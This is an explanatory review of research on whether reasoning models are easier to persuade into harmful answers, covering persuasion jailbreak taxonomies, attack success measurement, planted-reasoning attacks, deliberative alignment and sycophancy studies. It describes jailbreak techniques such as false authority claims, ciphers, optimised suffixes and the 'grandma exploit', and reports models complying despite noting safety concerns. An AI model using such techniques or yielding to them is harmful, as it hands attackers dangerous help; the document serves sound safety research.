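# Are reasoning models easier to talk into harmful answers?

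## What persuasion jailbreaks and reasoning models are

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A persuasion jailbreak does this in ordinary language by giving the model reasons or social cues to comply, such as a claim of authority, a moral argument, praise, or pressure kept up over several messages. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write working text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. It is disputed whether this text makes a model less or more vulnerable to persuasion.

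"Persuasion" has two meanings in this field. Belief persuasion means getting a model to change its answer about what is true, for instance to abandon a correct arithmetic answer. Compliance persuasion means getting a model to give help it would otherwise refuse, as persuasion jailbreaks do. A model could resist belief persuasion and still give in to compliance persuasion, so evidence about the first applies only indirectly to jailbreaks.

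### Where refusals come from

After its first training, a model continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers add that tendency later. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with the responses they want and adjust the model's weights to make those responses more probable. Most of the examples are ordinary requests with helpful replies, and a small share are harmful requests with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that a share of about 5% is often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that human raters prefer or that score well on automatic checks.

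The model learns more from these examples than the developers intend. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, took harmful requests from a safety training set and had GPT-4o rewrite them to keep only the harmless parts. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these rewritten requests. It refused all of them after fine-tuning on refusals alone, and 71% when the training also included ordinary requests. Looser paraphrases of the same requests lowered this to 45%. The model had learned to refuse partly in response to incidental wording. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces a similar problem to stock refusal phrases in the training data, which encourage models to rely on superficial cues.

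Both papers study harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, so applying their findings to jailbreaks is an inference, though a natural one. If wording helps to trigger a refusal, then rewording a harmful request may avoid the refusal, whatever reasons the new wording gives.

### Counting successes

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacked requests for which a judge (a person, model or rule) classifies the model's answer as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is a little misleading, because the rate counts requests, not attacks. If an attacker tries fifty wordings of a request, the request counts once, and many studies count it as a success if any one wording works.

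That makes the number of attempts very important. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a jailbreak with a 1% chance of success per attempt. Over ninety attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60%, even though the model is no weaker.

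The choice of judge matters about as much. Early studies counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, so gibberish passed. Other studies use a classifier trained for the task or ask a general language model to judge. StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring method, scores a refusal as zero and any other answer by how specific and convincing it is. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels on 400 responses. The best judge, which splits the harmful request into sub-questions and scores each one, agreed with people 92.3% of the time, while StrongREJECT agreed 89.5% of the time. On a harder set of 330 responses with the outright refusals removed, a judge that gives one overall verdict did much worse, and people disagreed with more than a third of the successes it reported.

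Such errors need not cancel out when researchers compare models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two systems both have a true failure rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge tends to undercount failures for one system and overcount them for the other, the expected attack success rates are 46% and 60%.

A persuasive prompt is longer than the plain request, perhaps more polite, and set in some context, so even perfect judging would not show whether persuasion caused the model to comply. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) wrote a matched control for every persuasive prompt, with similar length, tone and context but no persuasive element. Persuasion lift is compliance with the persuasive prompt minus compliance with its matched control.

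The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose researchers send 100 persuasive prompts and their 100 matched controls to two models. Model A gives harmful help in response to 60 of the persuasive prompts and 50 of the controls, a lift of 10 percentage points. Model B does so for 35 of the persuasive prompts and 10 of the controls, a lift of 25 points. Model A is less safe, but persuasion has a larger effect on model B.

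Persuasion experiments need controls because neutral text also affects behavior. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) reports that placing a neutral passage of matched length before a web task changed how long AI agents worked and how widely they searched.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, January 2024) is the reference catalogue of persuasion jailbreaks. It draws on research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing to list 40 techniques under 13 strategies. Some techniques, such as logical appeal and evidence-based persuasion, are arguments that give the model reasons to comply. Others are social cues, such as authority, praise or shared identity, which invite compliance without giving a reason for it. Most of the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles, which Meincke and colleagues use, are social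 cues. The list also includes threats, false promises and rumours.

Other jailbreaks don't use persuasion. An optimised suffix is a string of near-nonsense, found by automated search, that the attacker adds to the end of the request. A human reader would find no argument in it. Encodings hide the request in a cipher, in odd spelling or in a language that safety training barely covered. Role-play gives the model a character to play, and fiction places the request inside a story. Both change what the answer is presented as without giving the model a reason to provide it.

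Planted reasoning is a more recent possibility, in which the attacker writes text directly into the model's chain of thought and the model continues from it. The planted text may well contain arguments, but it appears as the model's own words, and a model without a chain of thought has no equivalent place to put it. The attack also requires control over the model's side of the conversation. Anyone running a downloadable model has that control, but the interface to Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests that begin the model's message for it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

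In practice, attackers mix these methods. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 master's students attack a small Italian-English model and sorted the 1,364 conversations into seven families of jailbreak, including persuasion. Persuasion appeared in 250 conversations, and 14.4% of those succeeded, compared with 6.4% of conversations in which the students used no technique. Most conversations had several labels, however, so the 14.4% success rate can't be attributed to persuasion alone.

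Some cases fit more than one family. A user who claims to need the answer for academic research is giving a reason, which counts as an argument under the definition above. Giarrusso and colleagues instead group this claim with role-play and fiction, as a harmless-looking frame around the request. Zeng and colleagues classify a user's false claim to be an expert as persuasion (under "misrepresentation"), but telling the model that *it* is an expert as role-play.

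Gradual escalation is also hard to classify. Zeng and colleagues class the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request prepares the way for a larger one, as a form of persuasion through commitment. Giarrusso and colleagues class requests that grow more harmful over several turns as "data poisoning", because earlier turns corrupt the context for later ones. The "grandma exploit" is a well-known trick that puts a request inside a sentimental story about a grandmother. Zeng and colleagues class it as an emotional appeal, though it could equally count as fiction.

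Researchers can use the matched control to test for persuasion in any family of prompts. If they can remove the reason or the social cue, keep the story and everything else the same, and see compliance fall, then persuasion contributed to the result.

### The 2024 experiment

Zeng and colleagues also tested their catalogue by having a language model rewrite harmful requests using each of the 40 techniques. They first tried 42 requests from 14 risk categories on GPT-3.5, which refused all of them in their plain form. Logical appeal, a form of argument, and authority endorsement, a social cue, were among the most effective techniques. Each worked more than 60% of the time in some categories, while threats did poorly.

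The well-known figures come from the second test, which used 50 requests. One "trial" meant trying the 40 techniques in turn until one worked. Within three trials, the attack success rate was 68% on Llama-2 7B Chat, 86% on GPT-3.5, 88% on GPT-4, and 0% on Claude 1 and Claude 2. Within ten trials, it reached 92% on Llama-2 7B Chat, 94% on GPT-3.5 and 92% on GPT-4.

In this test, GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a success. But ten trials of 40 techniques allowed as many as 400 prompts per request. With 400 independent attempts, a 1% chance of success per prompt would give a success rate of 98%. The real chances surely varied, and were far above 1% for some techniques, but the headline figures are still a poor measure of how often a single persuasive message works. Zeng and colleagues compared their prompts with plain requests and rival attacks, not with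 matched controls, so persuasion lift can't be calculated from the results.

They went on to try a range of defences. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, that remained after some of them.

| Defence | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 94 | 92 |
| Paraphrase the prompt | 34 | 58 | 60 |
| Break words into unusual pieces | 24 | 62 | 76 |
| Instruct the model to resist persuasion | 30 | 12 | 38 |
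| Replace the prompt with GPT-4's summary of it | 22 | 42 | 46 |
| Replace it with a specially trained model's summary | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The specially trained summariser reduces a persuasive prompt to its core request, which the target model then refuses. This is decent evidence that the attack worked because of the text around the request, though a summary removes length and soft wording along with the persuasion. The summariser also lowered GPT-4's score on MT-bench, a test of general helpfulness, from 8.97 to 6.65, while the instruction to resist persuasion lowered it only to 8.85.

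The same instruction cut the success rate of an optimised-suffix attack on GPT-3.5 from 86% to 0%. Based on this result, Zeng and colleagues suggested that nonsense suffixes may also be a form of persuasion, one that affects the model but is unreadable to people. A simpler explanation is that the instruction made the model more cautious about all prompts.

Their most relevant remark for the question of deliberation is that stronger models may be more vulnerable to persuasion because they understand it better. The evidence for this is slim. Within three trials, GPT-4 complied with 88% of requests and GPT-3.5 with 86%, a difference of one request out of 50, and after ten trials GPT-3.5 had the higher rate. Zeng and colleagues limited the remark to model families that are open to persuasion at all, since the Claude models did not fit it.

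None of these models had trained reasoning, and newer ones have long since replaced them all. The experiment shows that persuasion jailbreaks existed and could work well, but not how a chain of thought affects them. Nguyen and colleagues recently ran a smaller version, with five techniques, on two older models and on Qwen3-8B, which does have a thinking mode. By StrongREJECT's criteria, the prompts succeeded on 22% of requests to Llama 2, 100% to Vicuna and 36% to Qwen3-8B. Keyword matching gave 26%, 92% and 68%, nearly doubling the rate for Qwen3-8B. The three models also differ in design, training and settings, so the gaps between them can't be used to isolate the effect of reasoning.

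### Reasoning models and what to compare them with

Earlier chat models could also write out steps when a user asked, but reasoning models are trained to do so by default. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes this training for a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The developers first fine-tuned the model on long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and science. They then used reinforcement learning on 3,995 difficult problems whose answers could be checked automatically. Finally, they taught the model to answer without a chain of thought as well, by fine-tuning it on a mixture of responses with and without one.

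A thinking mode is a setting that turns a model's written deliberation on or off without changing its weights. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the software turns thinking off in Qwen3 by inserting an empty thinking block, after which the model answers directly.

A model whose thinking can be switched on and off allows the cleanest comparison, though an imperfect one, because size, training data and safety training are the same in both modes. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of 21 open models that handle images, video or sound as well as text, found an official thinking mode in 13 of them. In some, the switch also changes the prompt by adding a flag or a line about effort. When the experimenters kept thinking on in these models but left the chain of thought empty, accuracy on images and video was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower than with thinking off. Turning thinking off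 therefore removes the chain of thought and also switches the model to a different trained way of answering.

The comparison is impossible for some leading commercial models because their thinking can't be turned off. Anthropic lets users turn thinking off in Claude Opus 5 at all but the highest effort levels, but it is always on in Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. These models also adjust whether and how long they think for each request, so they may not think before answering even when thinking is on.

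Other studies compare two models that developers trained separately from a shared base, such as the "Instruct" and "Thinking" releases of Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B. These two are the same size, but anything in their later training may differ, including the examples of refusal. Such a difference is a confounder, meaning something other than deliberation that could produce the result.

Comparing two unrelated models, such as an older chat model from one company and a new reasoning model from another, adds confounders. The models differ in size, age, data and safety policy, and the newer one's training may have included published jailbreaks. If the newer model resists persuasion better, its chain of thought is only one of several possible causes.

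## Why deliberation could make a model easier or harder to persuade

A chain of thought could plausibly make a model easier or harder to persuade. The arguments for both possibilities depend on assumptions about how models refuse and how they use their written reasoning. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions directly.

### The case for greater susceptibility

The argument that deliberation makes a model easier to persuade has four premises:

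1. A model that does not deliberate refuses largely on surface features, such as alarming words.
2. A model that deliberates weighs the reasons a user gives it.
3. It cannot check many of the claims those reasons rest on.
4. False claims can therefore tip its weighing towards compliance.

If all four are true, a user with a convincing false story should be more likely to get a harmful answer from a model that deliberates than from one that mostly reacts to wording.

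Xue and colleagues' work on incidental wording supports premise 1. They also found that, in a model's internal states, the harmless requests it refuses are closer than the ones it accepts to the wording it has learned to refuse. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) cites two related earlier results. Shi and colleagues (2024) traced wrongful refusals to models' attention to harmful-sounding words, and Qi and colleagues (2025) found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer.

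Tests on harmful requests give the premise less support. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), one model refused every harmful request, with or without alarming keywords. Another refused 66% of harmful requests with keywords and 59% of those without, compared with 12% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. Wording had some effect, but actual harm had a much larger one. A model that can recognize harm without a chain of thought can presumably recognize an excuse too. Logical appeals worked on the models that Zeng and colleagues persuaded in 2024, which had not been trained to reason.

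Decent evidence supports part of premise 2. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that holding a particular chain of thought fixed made the model's choice between refusing and complying vary much less from run to run. The same experiments indicate that this choice is not entirely settled before the chain begins.

However, a chain of thought can also erode a refusal through some process other than weighing the user's reasons. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a simple classifier to read a "refusal score" from models' internal states as they handled harmful requests. In reasoning models with poor safety records, the score dropped sharply as the thinking ended, and cutting the thinking short led to more refusals. In models with better safety training, including Qwen3's thinking model, the score dropped little or not at all, and sometimes rose, so safety training seems to affect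 whether thinking erodes a refusal.

A model can also detect a problem without acting on it. In a small experiment, *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) converted a medical model's internal processing into readable text. Safety concerns appeared while the model was still reading 11 of the 14 unsafe requests it went on to refuse, and none of 20 harmless ones. In six further cases, the same concerns appeared, but no refusal formed and the model complied.

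Premise 3 is the least controversial, because a chat model usually has no way to confirm that a user is a nurse or that an employer approved a request. The chain of thought may also add unchecked claims, since Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found reasoning models inventing innocent assumptions about users. The best reply is that a model can handle an unchecked claim sensibly by considering how likely it is, whether it would justify helping if it were true, and how bad the result would be if it were false. The model should refuse some requests no matter who is asking.

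Even if every premise holds, the argument implies only that the deliberating model would have a higher persuasion lift, and that model could still have a lower attack success rate. A model that reacts only to wording could give harmful answers to both a gently worded persuasive prompt and its matched control, so its lift would be close to zero even though it was very unsafe.

### How much a claim of authority is worth

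Premise 4 assumes that an unverified claim pushes a model towards compliance. Whether it should do so depends on who tends to make the claim, which Bayes' rule expresses as follows:

P(benign | claim) = P(claim | benign) × P(benign) / P(claim)

Suppose that 95% of the people who make a certain request are benign, and that 30% of the benign askers and 60% of the malicious ones claim professional authority. Out of 1,000 askers, 285 of the 950 benign ones and 30 of the 50 malicious ones make the claim. About 90.5% of those 315 people are benign, so someone who claims authority is less likely to be benign than the average asker.

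If only 10% of malicious askers make the claim, that is five people, and 285 of the 290 claimants, or about 98.3%, are benign. The claim is then evidence that the asker is benign. If 30% of malicious askers made it, the same rate as among benign askers, it would carry no information.

A model that weighs the claim properly must also consider the stakes. Suppose helping one malicious asker does 30 times as much harm as helping one benign asker does good. Helping then makes sense only if benign askers outnumber malicious ones by more than 30 to 1. If 60% of malicious askers claim authority, the ratio of benign to malicious askers is 9.5 to 1 among people who make the claim and about 33 to 1 among those who don't, so the model should help only those who don't. If 10% of malicious askers claim authority, the ratios are 57 to 1 and about 15 to 1, so the model should help only those who make the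 claim. If the harm were 100 times the benefit, the model should refuse everyone in both cases.

So a model can take a claim of authority seriously and still refuse. But it has to estimate what share of the people making such claims are malicious. Malicious askers don't identify themselves, and more of them will claim authority once they learn that it works. A model that assumes 10% when the true figure is 60% will reach the wrong answer even if its reasoning is correct. This is the most convincing form of premise 4.

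### The case for greater resistance

The opposing argument is that jailbreaks work partly because models answer too quickly. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) lists the need to respond instantly, without time to reason through borderline cases, as one cause of safety failures. A chain of thought gives a model room to recall the relevant policy, detect manipulation, and find the flaw in a bad argument before acting on it.

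Psychologists describe something similar in people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a theory that people who recognise a message as an attempt to persuade them may resist it or examine it more closely. For example, followers who know that a company is paying an influencer are more likely to question the influencer's recommendation.

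In an example OpenAI gives from o1, its first full reasoning model, a user wrote a disallowed request in a simple letter cipher and told the model not to print the decoded text. o1 decoded the message in its chain of thought, concluded that the user was trying to trick it, went through the relevant policy and refused. The example concerns persuasion only indirectly, because the trick was a cipher. Still, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Deliberative Alignment* that a model could detect most jailbreaks in circulation just by considering whether the prompt looks like one.

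Reasoning about a safety policy before answering works better against obvious manipulation than against a plausible lie. Honest professionals mention their jobs too, so a claim of authority isn't suspicious in itself. Recalling the policy can even help the attacker. If the policy permits detailed answers for clinicians, recalling it accurately can lead the model to help anyone who convincingly claims to be one.

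### Deliberative alignment

A model can only recall a policy it has learned. In earlier methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use written rules to decide which answers to reward but don't show the model the rules, so it must infer them from examples. In 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the rules themselves and how to reason about them.

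The developers start with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. They collect prompts, sort them by safety category, and put the relevant policy before each one. The model then writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, scores these responses, and the developers discard the poor ones.

Next, the developers delete the policy text from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the shortened prompts, the chains of thought and the answers, so the model must learn to produce the policy's content from memory. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to improve how the model uses its chain of thought, with a reward model that has access to the policies.

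Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) explain in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that including every policy in every prompt, though simpler, makes prompts long and responses slow, and that the model may still overlook the rule it needs.

OpenAI reported in December 2024 that o1 far outperformed GPT-4o and other leading models of the time on a range of safety tests. It was better at refusing jailbreaks from the StrongREJECT collection and at answering XSTest prompts, which are harmless but sound unsafe. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deliberation, because GPT-4o both lacked a trained chain of thought and had not learned the text of the policies. Either difference could explain the gap. Mowshowitz notes that o1 did somewhat better when it had more computation for thinking, which is more direct evidence that deliberation itself helped. He adds that people had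 designed the jailbreaks in these tests to work on models without deliberative alignment, and he expected new ones aimed at o1's chain of thought.

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* later used a related method, training models to reason about the safety of each query, and found that they resisted unfamiliar kinds of attack much better. Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned six small non-reasoning models on safety reasoning written by seven reasoning models. The small models were not reliably safer when the reasoning came from a larger and more capable model.

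They then sampled eight answers from each student to every harmful prompt. For a significant fraction of the prompts on which a student had given an unsafe answer, more than half of the eight were safe. The student's internal states were also closer to those of the original model, before its safety training, when its answers were unsafe. When they selected the answer least like the original model's, the attack success rate fell by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the test, but scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by 8% and 11%.

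The failed answers often contained reasoning too, so Pathmanathan and Huang had taught their student models to deliberate without fully replacing the old behaviour. Their largest student had 14 billion parameters, and the students learned from another model's reasoning, while o1 learned from its own. The weakness may therefore be smaller in leading commercial models.

### Persuaded, deceived, moved or distracted

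A message can get a model to help in at least four ways, which both arguments treat as one thing, "persuasion". It can give the model a good reason, deceive it about a fact, influence it with a social cue, or distract it from what it is being asked to do. Deliberation could help the model handle some of these and make no difference to others.

Suppose a user asks a model to look for security weaknesses in a company's network and says, truthfully, that the company has hired them to test it. The authorisation is a good reason to help, so the model makes no mistake by complying. An automatic judge given only the request and the answer might still record a successful jailbreak.

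In the second version, an intruder sends the same message. The model is now deceived, although its reasoning may be no worse than before. Because the two prompts are identical, the model can't tell them apart by thinking longer about the text. It can only decide how far to trust such claims in general, or ask for evidence that an impostor would struggle to provide.

In the third version, the user argues that every network has weaknesses, so finding the ones in this network can't hurt anybody. The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow, and the model needs no outside information to detect the error. Deliberation should therefore help most in this case. If the model complies anyway, it may have assessed the argument badly, or it may have responded to the presence of an argument without assessing it. Researchers could test which happened by substituting a sound argument of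 the same length. If the sound argument works no better, the model probably isn't evaluating either one.

In the fourth version, the user praises the model's expertise. This praise has no bearing on whether the user is allowed to test the network, so a model that gives in has responded to a cue.

Any of these additions could also distract the model, because they all lengthen the prompt and make the request a smaller part of it. If distraction is the cause, an irrelevant passage should work just as well, and the matched control will show this.

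### The elaboration likelihood model

The best-known psychological theory of how arguments and cues persuade people is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in full in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). "Elaboration" means thinking carefully about the information relevant to an issue, including relating an argument to what one already knows. Persuasion takes the "central route" when people examine the arguments and the "peripheral route" when they rely on cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert or how many arguments there are. According to the theory, the more people scrutinise arguments, the more the quality of those arguments should matter and the less cues should matter.

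A classic experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recording that argued for a compulsory final exam for all seniors. The experimenters varied three things:

- **Personal relevance.** The exam would begin either the following year, when it could affect the students, or in ten years.
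- **Source.** The report came either from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or from a class at a local high school.
- **Argument quality.** The recording gave eight arguments, supported either by statistics and other data or by quotations, opinions and anecdotes.

The recordings were the same length and had the same speaker. The table shows the students' average attitudes to the exam on a standardised scale, where higher numbers are more favourable. A separate group that heard no recording scored −0.18.

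| Exam begins | Strong arguments, expert | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, expert | Weak arguments, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam could affect the students, their scores averaged 1.1 points higher after strong arguments than after weak ones, while the expert source added only 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, the difference between strong and weak arguments shrank to 0.3 and the effect of the source grew to 0.7.

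The pattern fits the theory well, but the change in the source's effect was barely statistically significant. The experimenters also varied how much the issue mattered to the students and inferred from this how much the students thought about it. Chaiken (1980) had already found a similar pattern with a likable speaker as the cue, and Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found it again with celebrity endorsements. Later results were less consistent. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* describes tests of whether personal stakes lead to unbiased thinking as "somewhat unstable", and suggests that the result depends on how much people already know about the topic.

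Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) dispute the idea of two routes. They argue that people treat both cues and arguments as evidence, and differ only in how much evidence they process. Claims of authority fit this view rather well, since "I am a doctor" could work as a status cue or as a premise in a reasonable argument about who is likely to be asking.

### Predictions for models

The table applies the three views to the security request. Each cell gives the expected change in persuasion lift when a model deliberates more.

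| Added to the request | Deliberation increases susceptibility | Deliberation protects | Elaboration likelihood model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True authorisation | Rises | Rises if the policy allows the help | Rises |
| False authorisation | Rises | Falls if the model discounts unsupported claims | Rises if it works as an argument, falls if it works as a cue |
| Fallacious argument | Rises | Falls | Falls |
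| Flattery | Little change | Falls | Falls |

Fallacious arguments provide the clearest test, because the first view predicts the opposite of the other two. Results for false authorisations are harder to interpret, because the elaboration likelihood model is compatible with either result. If deliberation made a model more open to arguments and less open to cues, the two effects could cancel out in a study that averages over many persuasion techniques.

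A theory of human attitudes may not apply to language models. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) draws on the theory, but with models as the persuaders. It proposes that future studies compare how well reasoning models and people persuade a target, while varying the route by which the target processes the message.

A long chain of thought may still contain little elaboration in Petty and Cacioppo's sense. They distinguish elaboration from effort, giving the example of an unprepared student who works hard to guess the correct answer on a multiple-choice test. Similarly, a reasoning model could spend thousands of words planning how to fulfil a request and none considering whether it should. This is a real possibility because developers train these models largely on mathematics and code, where the model should almost always do what the user asks.

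The theory also holds that people need both motivation and ability to evaluate an argument carefully. Someone who is motivated but lacks the relevant knowledge may fall back on cues, and a model that can't verify a user's job is in a similar position. More thinking would not remove that dependence on cues. Petty and Cacioppo also allow for biased elaboration, in which people mainly produce thoughts that favour one side. Training for helpfulness could bias a model's reasoning towards compliance, and deliberative alignment could bias it towards refusal, so two models that think for equally long might respond to the same argument in opposite ways.

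Finally, the theory is about what people come to believe or favour, while a jailbreak study measures what a model does. The medical model that noted safety concerns and complied anyway could do so without changing its assessment of the request.

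## Persuading a model to change a correct answer

Many studies of persuasion test models on facts instead of harmful requests. Researchers ask a model questions, keep the ones it answers correctly, and count how often it changes its answer when someone argues for a wrong one. These studies measure belief persuasion, so they are relevant to jailbreaks only if models that resist belief persuasion also tend to resist compliance persuasion.

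### Facts and refusals

Suppose a model correctly says that 17 × 24 is 408, and a user insists that it is 418. The model can multiply again, and the result is much stronger evidence than the user's insistence. More deliberation should therefore make the model more likely to keep its correct answer.

A model's refusal to look for weaknesses in a company's network depends on a policy and a guess about who is asking. Most of the evidence for that guess is the user's own message, and the model can't check the refusal by redoing a calculation.

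A model could therefore keep every correct arithmetic answer when challenged and still accept a plausible lie. Safety training might also make a model keep refusing a request whatever the user argues, even if it can be talked out of correct arithmetic answers.

Still, a model that gives up correct answers under pressure might also give up refusals, because strong sycophancy could weaken both. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Researchers often trace it to training on human ratings, since people tend to rate agreement highly.

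### Models persuading other models

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Disagreements in Reasoning* (since retitled *Reasoning or Rambling?*), had seven language models try to persuade one another on factual and opinion questions. Three of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B, took part with their thinking mode both on and off. The factual questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The opinion questions were 1,000 claims that a model could support, oppose or stay neutral on.

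In each factual trial, the target model first answered alone. If it was right, the experimenters told the persuader to assume that a particular wrong option was true and to argue for it. The target then read the argument and answered again. The persuasion rate is the share of initially correct answers that changed to the persuader's option, and the remain rate is the share that stayed correct. The rest changed to another wrong option. On opinion questions, the persuader tried to move the target one step, for example from support to neutral.

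Weaker targets gave in more often, while the persuader's ability made little difference. Persuasion also worked better on opinions than on facts. On factual questions, turning on the target's thinking cut the persuasion rate by 3.4 percentage points on average when the persuader sent only its finished argument, and by 10.4 points when it also sent its chain of thought. The first version of the paper gave reductions of 7.8% and 29.7%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Targets also kept their original answers more often with thinking on. Models not trained to reason showed a similar but smaller effect when asked to think step by step.

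This comparison is cleaner than most because the weights stay the same. However, the correct answer was always option A and the persuader's was always option D, so a model's preference for one letter could affect the results. Each configuration also faced persuasion only on questions it had answered correctly by itself. If thinking helps a model answer harder questions, the thinking version had to defend its answers to harder questions, and the comparison may understate its advantage.

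The evidence on opinions is weaker, because thinking made a large difference against only one of four persuaders. In a supplementary test, targets rated their agreement with each claim from 1 to 5, and a score of 1.0 meant the persuader had moved the target all the way to its own position. When Qwen2.5-7B was the persuader, Hunyuan-7B scored 0.53 with thinking on and 0.87 with it off, which Zhao and colleagues cite as evidence that thinking protects. With the other three persuaders, it scored 0.86 with thinking on and 0.90 with it off, 0.87 and 0.90, and 0.79 in both modes.

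### Argument, length and repetition

Zhao and colleagues also investigated why a persuader's chain of thought made its message more effective. They had Hunyuan-7B argue for wrong answers to MMLU questions, with Qwen2.5-7B as the target. They then replaced Hunyuan's reasoning with padding, random tokens or a repeated conclusion of the same length.

| Added to the persuader's argument | Persuasion rate (%) |
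|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3 |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8 |
| Meaningless padding symbols | 62.3 |
| Random tokens | 61.6 |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9 |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4 |

Real reasoning raised the persuasion rate by 19.5 points, and padding without any reasoning raised it by 16, about four-fifths as much. The rate rose with the length of the padding, from 47.0% for 20 tokens to 67.8% for 1,000. In another test, the added text was always 362 tokens long, the average length of Hunyuan's reasoning. Padding that stated the conclusion once persuaded the target about 73% of the time, and stating it ten times made almost no difference.

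Under the elaboration likelihood model, length and repetition count as cues rather than arguments. The padding result also fits the idea that extra text distracts a model from the question. But long runs of padding symbols are rare in normal use, so they may have disrupted the target model in a way that ordinary prose would not.

Content matters too, because mismatched reasoning made the persuader less effective than no reasoning did. The mismatched reasoning came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was defending the same wrong option. Its chain of thought may well have mentioned the correct answer or contradicted the argument it accompanied. But a coherent argument added little beyond what filler or a repeated claim did. Qwen2.5-7B has no trained reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reasoning model would be as sensitive to length.

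Bare assertions were also effective in *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025). The paper tested eight models without trained reasoning on multiple-choice questions, replying to each answer with a conflicting answer from another model. When the original answer was correct, a reply with the other model's full reasoning changed it 45.2% of the time. The rate fell to 34.3% when half of the reasoning was removed, and to 16.4% when the reply gave only the conflicting answer. Yet a casual sentence asserting what the answer "should be" succeeded 75.7% of the time.

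The last two messages contained no argument, so the difference in their effects must come from the wording around the answer. Only the formal version included a request to consider the new answer alongside the model's previous analysis. The model may have treated the casual sentence as an instruction, or checked its work less often after reading it.

Kim and Khashabi also found that models were somewhat sensitive to the quality of arguments. A language model scored 319 pairs of arguments on a 25-point scale. When the target model changed its answer, the challenger's argument scored on average 0.9 points higher than the original, and when the target kept its answer, it scored 2.6 points lower. But the challenger was right in some of these cases, and correct answers tend to come with better arguments, so the models may have recognised the correct answer without judging the argument for it.

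More capable models seem to respond more to the content of a message. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, compared six persuasion techniques from Zeng and colleagues with plain repetition of a wrong answer. Averaged over knowledge and safety questions, repetition changed 32.2% of the correct answers given by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Evidence-based persuasion changed 40.9%, logical appeals 40.3% and endorsements by authorities 40.2%. Emotional appeals, which also add text, changed only about 34%. In seven smaller open models, repetition changed 76.0% of correct answers, and no technique changed more.

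The two GPT models were therefore harder to persuade overall, but reasons and authority had a larger effect on them. This partly supports Zeng and colleagues' remark that stronger models may be more vulnerable, if "vulnerable" refers to persuasion lift. But the repeated assertions were shorter than the other messages, so they were not true matched controls.

### Nine reasoning models and one baseline

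Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) report the broadest comparison, in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*. They asked nine models that they classed as reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, common sense and popular misconceptions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they pushed back over eight rounds, in random order. They asked whether it was sure, disagreed, suggested a wrong answer, expressed disappointment, insulted it, claimed expertise, claimed that most people disagreed, or pretended to agree with it on a wrong answer.

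The main measure of consistency gives more weight to early rounds. If sᵢ is 1 when the answer in round i is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the score is

s₀ + s₁γ + s₂γ² + …

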